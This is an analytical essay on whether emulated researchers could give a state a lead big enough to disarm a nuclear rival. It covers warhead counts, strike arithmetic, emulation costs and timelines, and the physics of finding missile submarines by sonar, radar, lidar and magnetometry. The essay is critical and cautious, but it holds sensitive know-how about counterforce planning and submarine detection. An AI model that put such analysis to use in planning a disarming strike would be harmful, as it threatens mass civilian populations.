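# Could a research lead from brain emulation defeat nuclear deterrence?

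## What must a disarming first strike achieve?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. For about seventy years it has limited what strong states can do to weaker nuclear-armed ones, because even a badly beaten nuclear power can still destroy its opponent's cities. This limit holds only while no state has the technology to destroy, paralyse or shoot down a rival's nuclear forces in time. A state that gained a lead of many years over a nuclear-armed rival in military research might therefore ask whether it could attack that rival without being destroyed in return.

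One possible source of such a gain is whole brain emulation. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has yet made one. With enough hardware, a computer could run an emulated engineer faster than a biological brain works, and could run thousands of copies at once. Here, "research lead" means the advantage of a state whose emulated researchers produce military technology faster than its rivals can. "The leading state" is the state with that advantage, and "the rival" is the nuclear-armed state whose deterrent it might defeat. Almost nothing has been published on emulations and nuclear forces together. Most of the relevant writing is about artificial intelligence (AI), and its arguments apply to emulations only where they depend on the speed of research and not on who or what does it.

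Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a state is deterred when its aims look too costly or uncertain, or when the penalty it expects outweighs the gain. The penalty for a nuclear attack is a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive. *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished a balance in which either side could obliterate the other from one in which both could, whoever struck first. Only the latter leaves no reward for striking first.

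Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A state might attempt it merely to reduce the damage it will suffer. A disarming strike must also leave the victim unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage, meaning damage so great that no gain from the attack would make up for it. No agreed number of warheads marks that threshold, and governments would differ over it. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay on pimpale's personal blog, treats an attacker's willingness to lose "a city or two" as a large part of what counts as success. If losses are counted in single cities, a handful of surviving warheads could decide whether the strike succeeds.

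### The forces an attacker would have to defeat

A silo is a hardened underground shaft that protects a missile against all but a very close nuclear explosion. Silos cannot move, and analysts find them in commercial satellite pictures, so a missile's survival depends on thick concrete and a quick launch. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that it holds another 50 silos ready to receive stored missiles. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are empty must aim at least one accurate warhead at each of the 450. The defender may also fire its missiles before those warheads land, a practice called launch on warning.

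A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a nuclear missile. It survives by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China have mobile launchers, but the United States does not. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says this is because the American public would not accept nuclear missiles on its roads.

Missile submarines are nuclear-powered boats that carry long-range nuclear missiles and hide in the ocean. American patrols last 77 days on average. CSIS describes these boats as the main guarantor of the second strike, and most specialists would agree.

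Bombers are the weakest part of the force when nobody expects an attack. Neither American nor Russian bombers carry nuclear weapons in normal times, so crews must load them and then get the aircraft away from bases that every opponent has mapped. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on satellite images, that Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers at two air bases on 1 June 2025. Russia then dispersed its newer Tu-160s and moved most of its Tu-95s to a base in the Far East. The attack is direct evidence that even a state without nuclear weapons can destroy bombers at known airfields, but it is not evidence about the vulnerability of silos or submarines.

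One group of researchers at the Federation of American Scientists produces the best public counts of all these forces. The group also writes the annual chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute. The table combines their estimates for early 2026.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
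| Of these, deployed | about 1,770 | about 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Long-range land-based missiles | 400, all in silos | about 324, in silos and on mobile launchers | more launchers than either of the others, in silos and mobile; many may be empty |
| Missile submarines | 14, with 8 to 10 at sea | 13, about 11 of them armed | near-continuous patrols, perhaps with nuclear warheads aboard |
| Nuclear bombers | about 60 | about 60 | older bombers gaining a nuclear role; a new type in development |

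"Deployed" warheads here are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest are in storage and need preparation before use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian.

Countries differ greatly in how much of their arsenal is out of sight on an ordinary day. An American submarine normally carries about 90 warheads, so the eight to ten boats at sea hold roughly 720 to 900, between two-fifths and half of the country's deployed warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the same load per boat, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* gives the same number of boats on patrol, though both may well draw on the same estimates.

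Russia usually has one ballistic missile submarine from each of its two classes in maintenance. The other 11 carry about 704 deployed warheads, an average of 64 each. In peacetime, some of these 11 are in port at any given moment, so fewer than 11 are at sea.

China still keeps the vast majority of its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda base their figure of 34 partly on private remarks by American officials that a patrolling Chinese submarine may carry armed missiles, and they consider the figure quite uncertain. The US Department of Defense says that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, but there is no public evidence that these missiles carry nuclear warheads. The Russian figures have also become less certain, because Russia has shared no data on its forces since September 2022. New START, the treaty that required Russia to share this data,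 expired in February 2026.

### Three routes to disarming a rival

Lalwani sets out three ways to defeat a second strike. A state could destroy its rival's whole arsenal before the rival can use it, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks the rival's leaders use to decide on a launch and send the order to their forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

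Each route would have to be almost perfect if the attacker relied on it alone. Some simple arithmetic makes the point. Let *N* be the number of warheads the rival has ready on missiles, *d* the share that the attacker destroys, *b* the share of the survivors that never receive a launch order, and *m* the share of launched warheads that the defence stops. The number that arrive is then

$$N(1-d)(1-b)(1-m).$$

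Russia has about 1,596 warheads on ballistic missiles. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that an attacker destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving about 80. If blocked communications prevent half of those from being launched and missile defence intercepts 80 per cent of the rest, about eight arrive. To get the same result by destruction alone, the attacker would have to destroy 99.5 per cent of the warheads. In pimpale's view, AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible, but missile defence has the deciding role because even a well-executed attack will probably miss some warheads, and the attacker needs to be confident of stopping them.

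The formula leaves out timing, which makes the routes more dependent on one another than the multiplication suggests. If warheads destroy the silos first, the crews of mobile launchers and submarines have a reason to fire. Disabling the command network first is no safer, because the loss of contact is itself a warning. Under its published 2024 doctrine, Russia could use nuclear weapons after an attack on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia also appears to have prepared for broken communications. A regiment at Yurya operates missiles that analysts believe carry a backup transmitter for launch codes instead of a warhead.

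Moving targets leave the attacker even less time. Once a launcher or submarine drops out of view, the area it could be in grows every minute. The attacker therefore needs current locations for every hidden weapon at the same moment, and its warheads must reach all of them and the silos within a few minutes of one another. Its interceptors must already be in place.

Submarines put the heaviest demand on such a plan because all the warheads on a boat survive or are destroyed together, so a plan that looks reassuring on average can still fail catastrophically if it misses one boat. If one American boat escapes with its usual 90 warheads, a defence that stops nine in ten still lets nine through. The most common type of warhead on these boats has a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The same defence would let through about six warheads from a Russian boat carrying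 64. Winter-Levy gives a figure of up to 200 warheads per submarine, which is close to the theoretical maximum for the American design (24 missiles with eight warheads each) and about twice the normal load, but his argument also holds at the normal load.

Blocking communications helps an attacker less against a submarine than against a silo. A submarine that can stay at sea for 77 days or more does not need to fire in the first hour, so the attacker would have to keep it cut off for weeks or find it in the meantime.

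The number of boats matters as well. Suppose an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of nine submarines at sea. The chance of destroying all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. At 99 per cent per boat it rises to about 91 per cent, which still leaves about a 9 per cent chance that at least one survives. Real attempts would not be independent. A sensor that can find one boat should find others of the same class, and a single change in equipment or behaviour that hides the boats again, if the attacker has not noticed it, could save the whole fleet. An attacker with a research lead might therefore destroy all the submarines, or none, more often than this calculation implies.

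The target's allies make a disarming strike harder. If China attacked the United States, it would also have to reckon with Britain and France, which have about 120 and 280 deployed warheads respectively. Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol. In July 2025 the two governments declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces against extreme threats to Europe. As pimpale concedes, it is doubtful that either would retaliate on behalf of a destroyed ally, but an attacker would have to bet that neither would.

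### Surprise in peacetime and attack on an alerted rival

The difficulty of a disarming strike depends heavily on its timing, and the easiest case is an attack without warning in peacetime. According to pimpale, missiles are then in silos, bombers on airfields, mobile launchers in their garrisons and many submarines in port. The attacker still has the hard tasks of locating the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before anyone orders a launch.

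That account depends on the claim that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison during peacetime, but the essay is a weak source for this. Kristensen and colleagues offer some indirect support, describing satellite pictures of entire Russian mobile missile brigades on temporary concrete pads because construction is unfinished. This suggests that the vehicles spend much of their time at known places. The evidence on China is more mixed, because its missile force now holds "high alert duty" drills that keep part of it at heightened readiness. An attacker therefore could not assume that it would find every launcher in its garrison.

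On these figures, the three countries are very different targets in peacetime. An attacker would have to find eight to ten American submarines before anything else was worth attempting, but perhaps only one Chinese submarine. Most Chinese warheads would be in storage and unusable until crews brought them out. This weakness is probably temporary, since China is adding warheads, loading silos and building an early-warning system. An attacker that gained a research lead in ten years would therefore face a harder target.

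A disarming strike is harder against an alerted rival, because its mobile launchers leave their garrisons, its submarines put to sea and its bombers disperse. The US Navy could bring another four or five submarines to full alert within hours or days, and since 2019 American bomber crews have practised moving between many small airfields, some of them in Canada. Dispersal turns fixed targets, which an attacker can plan against for years, into moving ones that it must find on the day of the strike. Governments are most likely to consider a first strike during a crisis or a war, when the rival has already taken these steps.

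A leading state could try to preserve surprise by hiding its preparations. pimpale's essay gives the example of a network of orbital weapons disguised as data centres in space. Secrecy denies the rival time to adapt, but a single successful spy could expose the preparations, and secrecy is useful only if the leading state actually attacks. The leading state could instead reveal the new capability and demand submission, which might win without a war. A government that received such a demand would disperse its forces at once, so the capability would have to work against a rival at full alert.

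## Which parts of a weapons programme could emulated researchers speed up?

Emulations would add to a state's research effort mainly because they are software. A state that had emulated a sonar engineer with twenty years of training could copy the file and start a second engineer with the same training. Copying would end the shortage of trained people that limits most military research. Many copies could try different approaches at once, and running them faster would shorten work in which each step depends on the one before.

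Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a project using emulations could avoid losing output to fatigue, boredom and sleep. It could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, start a new copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It would work only with emulations who accepted deletion. He calls a group of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism".

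The economist Robin Hanson doubts that repeatedly resetting emulated workers to the same saved state would suit research. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that copies assigned to different tasks will adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A project that keeps resetting them therefore loses much of its capacity to innovate. A weapons programme needs specialists who remember earlier failures, so it would probably have to keep many long-lived copies and coordinate them much as any large organisation does with its staff.

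### What writers on emulation have said about disarming rivals

Shulman suggests that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, and that a large enough economic or technological lead "could enable a leading power to disarm others". He doesn't name any sensor or weapon that would make this possible.

Shulman argues that a superorganism would tolerate far more damage than ordinary people would. If a first strike destroyed the rival completely but retaliation killed 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants, ordinary people would consider the result a catastrophe. In his view, it would be no worse for a superorganism than routine deletion, because new hardware could soon run replacement copies. If he is right, a strike that leaves dozens of enemy warheads intact might still look worthwhile. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post about AI and deterrence,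 made the same point about AI systems restored from backup. The author agreed that states which care less about immediate losses need a smaller lead before they will strike, but expected a democratic United States to hold back unless it was almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response.

The thought experiment doesn't fit the early decades of emulation well. A state with a research lead would still have biological citizens and leaders, most of them in or near cities. Its emulations would also depend on large data centres and power stations, which are easy to find and slow to rebuild. Hanson grants that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but he doubts that shared values would spread far beyond teams of closely related copies. He therefore gives little reason to expect a whole state to think like a superorganism.

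Shulman and Armstrong make the most direct claim about nuclear forces, in an extended abstract on AI arms races. They consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and research speeds up enormously. A rival only months behind could then be many technological generations behind. They argue that a gap of that size is much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. They compare it with the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Using that monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb would have meant a terrible war. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the human and moral harm of bombing 20 Soviet cities as incalculable, and contrasts it with a technology that could disarm every other state safely.

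This argument rests on the speed of research, so it applies to emulations too. But it treats each new generation of designs as a new generation of weapons. A satellite must be built before it can find a submarine, and the abstract does not discuss how long the leader would need to build what its researchers had invented.

### When emulation might arrive and what it would cost

Neuroscientists are a long way from a human emulation. As of 2026, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The simulation reproduces basic movement but cannot learn, although biologists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for nearly forty years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections between them.

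In a piece accompanying the State of Brain Emulation 2025 report, Max Schons guessed that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and come in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions and come by the late 2040s. Both guesses depend on success with a much smaller brain, and he says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The roadmap that Shulman relied on in 2010 had already suggested the middle of the century.

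The emulations Schons forecasts may also be less useful than a researcher. Most current work simulates how neurons fire but leaves out how the connections between them change over hours and days. Without those changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not remember the morning's experiment in the afternoon. If the rules of learning were slightly wrong, the emulation might behave like the original person on a drug. The scanning methods nearest to practical use also cut the brain into slices, so a state that wanted to emulate its best missile designer would have to wait for that person to die or find a volunteer.

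A 2026 calculation, based on the more detailed brain model in the same report, estimates that running one emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use. Memory is the limiting factor. The amount of arithmetic is manageable if the software updates a connection only when a signal reaches it, but the computer must still hold 3 to 5 petabytes describing the state of every connection. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing those data uncompressed would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Most of the published range is therefore attainable only if engineers can compress the data.

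Speed has a separate limit, because the software must advance every neuron in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any of them starts the next. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic for a step takes about 11 microseconds. That fits within the 20 microseconds available per step at five times human speed, but not the 10 available at ten times. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real time.

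At two dollars per chip-hour, one emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour, so an early research lead would be small. If an emulation used 20,000 chips and worked around the clock at five times human speed, which is as generous as the estimate allows, it would do 840 hours of work a week, as much as 21 engineers. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. One per cent of that stock would run 20 emulations, which would do the work of about 420 engineers. This would cost roughly $7 billion a year, compared with about $175 million to hire 420 senior engineers at $200 an hour.

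The first state to emulate a human would therefore gain almost no research capacity, beyond the ability to copy a few people who are very hard to replace. A serious lead would require emulations that need much less computing. That may be possible, because Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is hundreds of times lower than what simulating its biology in this detail would take. But it is uncertain whether anyone can simplify an emulation that far and still have the same engineer.

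AI weakens the case further, because AI that can do most research will probably arrive before emulations do. 20,000 chips could run more than a thousand copies of a present-day AI model. Even with help from AI that can do most research, making the first human emulation would take at least six months, and probably more than a year, because laboratory neurons need time to mature and the tissue must be prepared and scanned. Emulations would then give a state a lead only if governments had restricted AI, or if emulations could do something that AI could not.

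Eckersley and Sandberg judged in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would be safer if it came early, because slow processors would make its effects gradual. Current cost estimates fit that view. If neuroscience takes until the 2060s and computing keeps getting cheaper, thousands of copies might follow the first successful emulation within months, creating a far more dangerous lead.

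Eckersley and Sandberg also expect emulation to be more destabilising for international politics if computing time is easy to steal. Theft of the emulations themselves could also erode a research lead, because a rival with its own data centres could put the stolen researchers to work. Copying 3 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 28 days, so a thief would need either weeks of access or help from someone inside the building.

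### Thinking and physical work

Suppose nevertheless that a state has thousands of fast, affordable emulations. A commenter on *total nano domination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how much research time goes on thinking and how much on running simulations and physical experiments. Faster emulated physicists would analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, more quickly and design better experiments, but the accelerator would produce collisions at the same rate.

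The tasks in a counterforce programme divide in the same way.

| Task | Thinking | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | extracting faint signals from sonar and radar data; designing underwater drones | surveying the ocean in every season; building and placing sensors |
| Tracking mobile launchers | recognising vehicles in images; planning satellite coverage | building and launching satellites |
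| Destroying silos | designing guidance systems; planning the attack | flight tests; producing and deploying missiles |
| Intercepting surviving missiles | designing interceptors; writing tracking software | interception tests; mass production; launch |

An invented example shows how much the physical column matters. Let a programme take ten years with human researchers: four years of thinking, two of testing, and four of production and deployment. If emulations think *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the programme takes

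$$T = \frac{4}{k} + 2 + 4 \text{ years}.$$

At a hundred times human speed, emulated researchers would do four years of thinking in about two weeks, and the whole programme would take just over six years. Infinite speed would save only two more weeks. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part originally took.

At five times human speed, the limit in the cost estimate above, the programme takes 6.8 years. Going from five to a hundred times human speed would save only another nine months. A state in this position would gain more from a second factory or test range than from faster emulations, because the emulations would spend most of their time waiting. At a hundred times human speed, a two-month gap between flight tests would feel like almost seventeen years to the emulations, and the programme would presumably switch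 them off until the data came in.

Real programmes mix the two kinds of work more than the formula allows. Engineers design a missile, fly it, find out what broke and redesign it. Better analysis after each flight could reduce the number of flights needed, and a good simulation could replace some of them. Careful design might also make a weapon easier to manufacture. If such improvements halved the testing time, and new factories halved the time for production and deployment, the programme in the example would take about three years.

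The faster published forecasts need savings of that kind to be plausible. Pimpale's essay on counterforce estimates that it would take two to five years to get from a sufficient AI lead to a usable first-strike capability, but acknowledges that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more cautious about construction. It notes that even the Trump administration estimated three years for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, and considers that estimate optimistic.

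The six-year minimum does not apply where the hardware already exists. A better method of detecting submarines in sonar recordings requires no new factory if the navy already has the hydrophones, and engineers could install it within days. The same holds for recognising launchers in satellite images or finding flaws in a rival's computer networks. An attacker could make such gains in secret, since the rival would see no new launches or unusual test flights. In the early years, emulated researchers would therefore be most dangerous where existing sensors collect the necessary data but nobody has yet worked out how to use it.

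### Would cheaper thinking make weapons ten times cheaper?

Cheap intellectual labour might also make the physical work cheaper. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by about a factor of ten, even without progress in robotics. A leading state might then be able to afford large satellite networks and enough interceptors to offset each new enemy missile for less than the missile cost.

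Pimpale's evidence is mostly about spacecraft and rockets. He cites a 2021 index by Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. He also uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales make up 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is cost of revenues, the direct cost of making and launching what they sell. Pimpale regards the first two categories as mainly intellectual work, and the third as a mixture of manual labour, engineering and bought components.

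Even if AI did all the research and office work for free, neither company's products would become anywhere near ten times cheaper. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so the company that spends 28 per cent on research spends 51 per cent on direct costs, and the one that spends 48 per cent on research spends 31 per cent on direct costs. With only direct costs left, the first company's total costs would fall by about half and the second's by a factor of 3.2. To reach a factor of ten, they would also have to cut their direct costs by about 80 and 68 per cent respectively. Even the reductions without direct cost cuts are overestimates, because part of the research budget goes on propellant, test stands and hardware.

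Pimpale answers that components also contain a great deal of intellectual labour. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Makers sell so few that each buyer pays a large share of the research and qualification testing. This is a fair point, and if it held for every supplier, and for their suppliers in turn, a tenfold reduction in cost would be conceivable. But qualification testing is partly physical, and the price is high mainly because volumes are low. A government that ordered ten thousand star trackers would spread the development cost over all of them and pay far less for each, with or without AI, and so would a rival that ordered as many.

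A second difficulty is that free research would save proportionately less on large orders, because a programme pays for development once but for materials and assembly with every unit. Both launch companies spend heavily on research relative to what they produce. Research would be a much smaller share of the total cost in a programme that built tens of thousands of interceptors. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence than in commercial spaceflight, because defence contractors pay for extra documentation and for staff with security clearances. That probably raises the share of intellectual work, though he gives no figures for it. His evidence supports a two- or threefold reduction in cost. A tenfold reduction is possible, but depends on what happens throughout the supply chain.

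Some of the argument about AI applies equally well to emulations, and some applies better. Pimpale concedes in his longer essay that current AI systems reason poorly about physical objects, and he calls automated hardware design speculative. An emulated mechanical engineer would not have that weakness. Pimpale's point about clearances also applies, since a government could vet one person thoroughly and then copy that person. It would still have to keep checking copies whose experiences had changed them. The longer essay's suggestion that AI systems could pass memories directly to one another does not apply to emulations, for the reason Hanson gave about merging minds.

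The saving would not apply to early emulations. Pimpale's reduction depends on labour that costs almost nothing, but the estimates above put an hour of emulated work at $8,000 or more, at least 40 times the price of a senior engineer. If a company spent half its budget on intellectual labour and moved all of that work to emulations at that price, its total costs would rise about twentyfold. Until emulations cost less than human engineers, a government could use them to save time on the few most urgent problems, but it would still pay full price for every satellite and interceptor.

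## Could missile submarines be found and followed?

Missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks almost every signal that sensors in the air or in space depend on. It absorbs radar waves within centimetres and most other radio waves within a few metres. Visible light fades within a few hundred metres, even in the clearest ocean. Sound, however, can travel tens of kilometres and sometimes much farther, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening.

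The ocean also distorts sound, in ways that change with place and season. Sound travels faster in warmer water and at higher pressure, so its path curves, and a boat beneath a warm surface layer may be almost inaudible to a ship above. Waves, animals and merchant ships add noise. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and that off the Chinese island of Hainan a small change in direction can change the loss of sound along the path by a factor of 100 to 1,000. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that climate change is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas the paper covers. Submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

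### What a hydrophone can pick up

A hydrophone is an underwater microphone, and passive sonar means listening with hydrophones without sending out any sound. Engineers express its performance in decibels (dB), a scale on which adding 10 dB multiplies the power of a sound by ten and adding 20 dB multiplies it by a hundred. A passive sonar can detect a boat when

$$SL - TL - NL + AG \geq DT.$$

- *SL*, the source level, is the loudness of the boat as it would be one metre away.
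- *TL*, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- *NL*, the noise level, is the background noise at the sonar, in the same band of frequencies.
- *AG*, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many hydrophones, which lets the operators favour sound from one direction and suppress noise from the others.
- *DT*, the detection threshold, is the margin by which the signal must exceed the remaining noise before the operators can report a contact without too many mistakes.

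For illustration, a very quiet boat might have a source level of 110 dB, with noise of 65 dB, an array gain of 20 dB and a threshold of 5 dB. The sonar can then detect the boat if the sound loses no more than 110 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 60 dB on the way. If the sound spreads out evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss at a distance of *r* metres is 20 log₁₀ *r*. This reaches 60 dB at 1,000 metres, so the boat is audible only within that distance.

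One sensor of this kind covers about 3.1 square kilometres. To watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean at once, a navy would need about 3.2 million sensors, even if the circles they cover fitted together without gaps. The table shows the effect of better processing, using an invented price of $50,000 per sensor.

| Improvement | Detection range | Sensors needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 km | 3.2 million | $160 billion |
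| 6 dB | 2 km | 0.8 million | $40 billion |
| 20 dB | 10 km | 32,000 | $1.6 billion |

A 6 dB improvement in software would therefore reduce the hardware needed by three-quarters. It is less clear how many decibels emulated researchers could gain, because analysts can influence only the array gain and the detection threshold.

Array gain comes mostly from hardware. When noise arrives evenly from all sides, combining *N* hydrophones yields at most about 10 log₁₀ *N* dB, so the 20 dB in the example already takes 100 hydrophones at each station. Another 20 dB would take 10,000. The navy would then need only a hundredth as many stations, but the same total number of hydrophones. Software can exceed this limit where a few loud ships make most of the noise, by cancelling the sound from their directions, but not where the noise comes from waves across the whole surface.

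The detection threshold falls if the sonar listens for longer. For a simple detector that measures total sound energy, ten times the listening time gains about 5 dB, so a 20 dB gain takes 10,000 times as long. A sonar that now listens for one minute would have to listen for about a week, and the boat would have moved by then. Software that looks for a known, steady tone from the boat's machinery can do better, but only while the tone is still regular when it reaches the sonar. Stefanick notes that random changes in the water break up this regularity over time and distance, which limits the benefit of longer listening and longer arrays.

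Operators could also lower the detection threshold and accept more false alarms. Suppose each of the 3.2 million sensors checks for a boat once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. That would produce about 4,600 false alarms a day in a search for eight to ten American boats. If emulations became cheap, a copy of the navy's best sonar analyst could examine each one. This would help where the recordings contain clues that present software misses, but if noise has hidden the clues, someone would have to send an aircraft or a ship to look.

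Rising background noise can also erase gains of a few decibels, even if no one is trying to hide submarines. Noise from shipping along the Chinese coast has been doubling every decade. Twenty more years at that rate would raise it by 6 dB, enough to cancel the improvement in the second row of the table.

The example is pessimistic for waters where the surface and the seabed trap sound between them, or where a deep layer channels it. Sound weakens more slowly with distance there, so each decibel gained adds more range. In 2021 Jingyi Wang and colleagues, whose estimates Stefanick reproduces, calculated how far away American systems could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a main exit from the East China Sea to the Pacific. They estimated that a long seabed array listening for machinery tones could detect a slow submarine at 30 to 63 kilometres, and an array towed behind a ship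 at only 1 to 6 kilometres. Even with a range of 50 kilometres, a navy would need about 1,300 of the seabed arrays to cover 10 million square kilometres, and American missile submarines would be harder to detect because they are quieter than Chinese ones.

### Sonar pulses, radar, lasers and magnetism

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It works however quiet the submarine is, so navies have come to rely on it more as submarines have become quieter. But the sound has to travel out and back, so under spherical spreading, a 20 dB improvement multiplies the range by only about three, compared with ten for passive sonar. In the Yellow Sea, a sonar operating at 10 kilohertz has a range of roughly 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. The seabed, wrecks and shoals of fish also return echoes, and rubber-like coatings on the hull weaken the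 submarine's echo. The submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so they have time to leave.

A navy can reduce this last problem by putting the loud transmitters in one place and silent receivers in many others. The submarine's crew can then locate the transmitters but not the receivers. Such a network is very effective in waters that the navy controls. Across an open ocean, every transmitter would reveal its position to an enemy who could jam or sink it.

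Radar satellites might detect a submerged submarine by its effect on the surface, though they cannot detect the boat itself. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and slow underwater waves behind it, and these sometimes spread upwards and change the pattern of ripples on the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked on the idea from the 1970s. A simulation by Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin, which Stefanick quotes, found that a wake can show up in radar images under suitable conditions. The chance drops dramatically when the submarine is slow or deep, when the wind is strong, or when the radar's distance is large relative to its speed, as a satellite's is. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. Ships and natural underwater waves also leave surface patterns, so making the detection software more sensitive produces more false alarms.

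Wake detection still deserves attention if a country gains a research lead, because radar satellites already image the sea and a navy can test any new method on its own submarines, whose positions it knows. Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite can detect slow, deep submarines reliably and with few false alarms. However, the public record is biased, since a navy that had found such a method would keep it secret.

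Lidar uses laser pulses in the way that radar uses radio waves, and blue-green light penetrates water well enough to reach a submarine near the surface, but the laser's power limits the search. A satellite in low orbit passes over the ground at about seven kilometres a second. Stefanick assumes that it would need to land at least three pulses on a submarine ten metres wide to distinguish it from the background, which requires about 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need about two kilowatts; laser weapons start at around ten kilowatts. If each pulse lit a patch about as wide as the submarine, the satellite would search some 250 square kilometres an hour, hardly more than a slow submarine can search with sonar. The laser also could not penetrate cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and 80 per cent of the time. Any object ten metres across would register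 as a possible submarine.

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect the distortion from about one kilometre away. Some developers of quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields by their effect on atoms, claim a range of six kilometres. Because the signal falls with the cube of the distance, that range would require an instrument about 216 times as sensitive.

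If the claim were true, it would matter more than any of the laser schemes. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour and detecting submarines up to six kilometres away on either side would search 4,800 square kilometres an hour, so about 90 aircraft in the air at all times could cover 10 million square kilometres in a day. A rich state could afford that. But a more sensitive instrument would also pick up the magnetic effects of waves and seabed rocks more clearly, and would be easier to fool with a decoy. Electric-field sensors work only within tens of metres, and gravity measurements from ships and aircraft cannot resolve features smaller than about a kilometre.

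### From a first detection to a destroyed boat

A single detection has little military use. The attacker must also identify the contact as a missile submarine and not a merchant ship, a whale, an attack submarine or a decoy. It must then track the boat by linking successive detections, so that it always knows roughly where the boat is. Finally, a weapon must arrive before the boat moves out of reach.

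Movement makes old information worthless very quickly. If a boat can travel at speed *v* in any direction, then after a time *t* it may be anywhere within a circle with the area

$$A = \pi v^2 t^2.$$

The area of uncertainty is the circle a submarine could have reached since it was last located. For a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, it covers about 79 square kilometres after half an hour, 314 after one hour and 181,000 after a day. Any error in the original position enlarges the circle further. The aircraft in the magnetometer example would pass over each part of the ocean once a day, so their information would be half a day old on average. A long-range missile takes around half an hour to arrive, so even if the attacker knew the submarine's exact position at launch, the submarine could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres when the missile arrived.

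Identification is the stage that the defender can most easily disrupt. An underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine makes an adequate decoy. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres. In shallow water, the high frequencies that would expose a decoy fade with distance, so decoys are hardest to recognise from far away.

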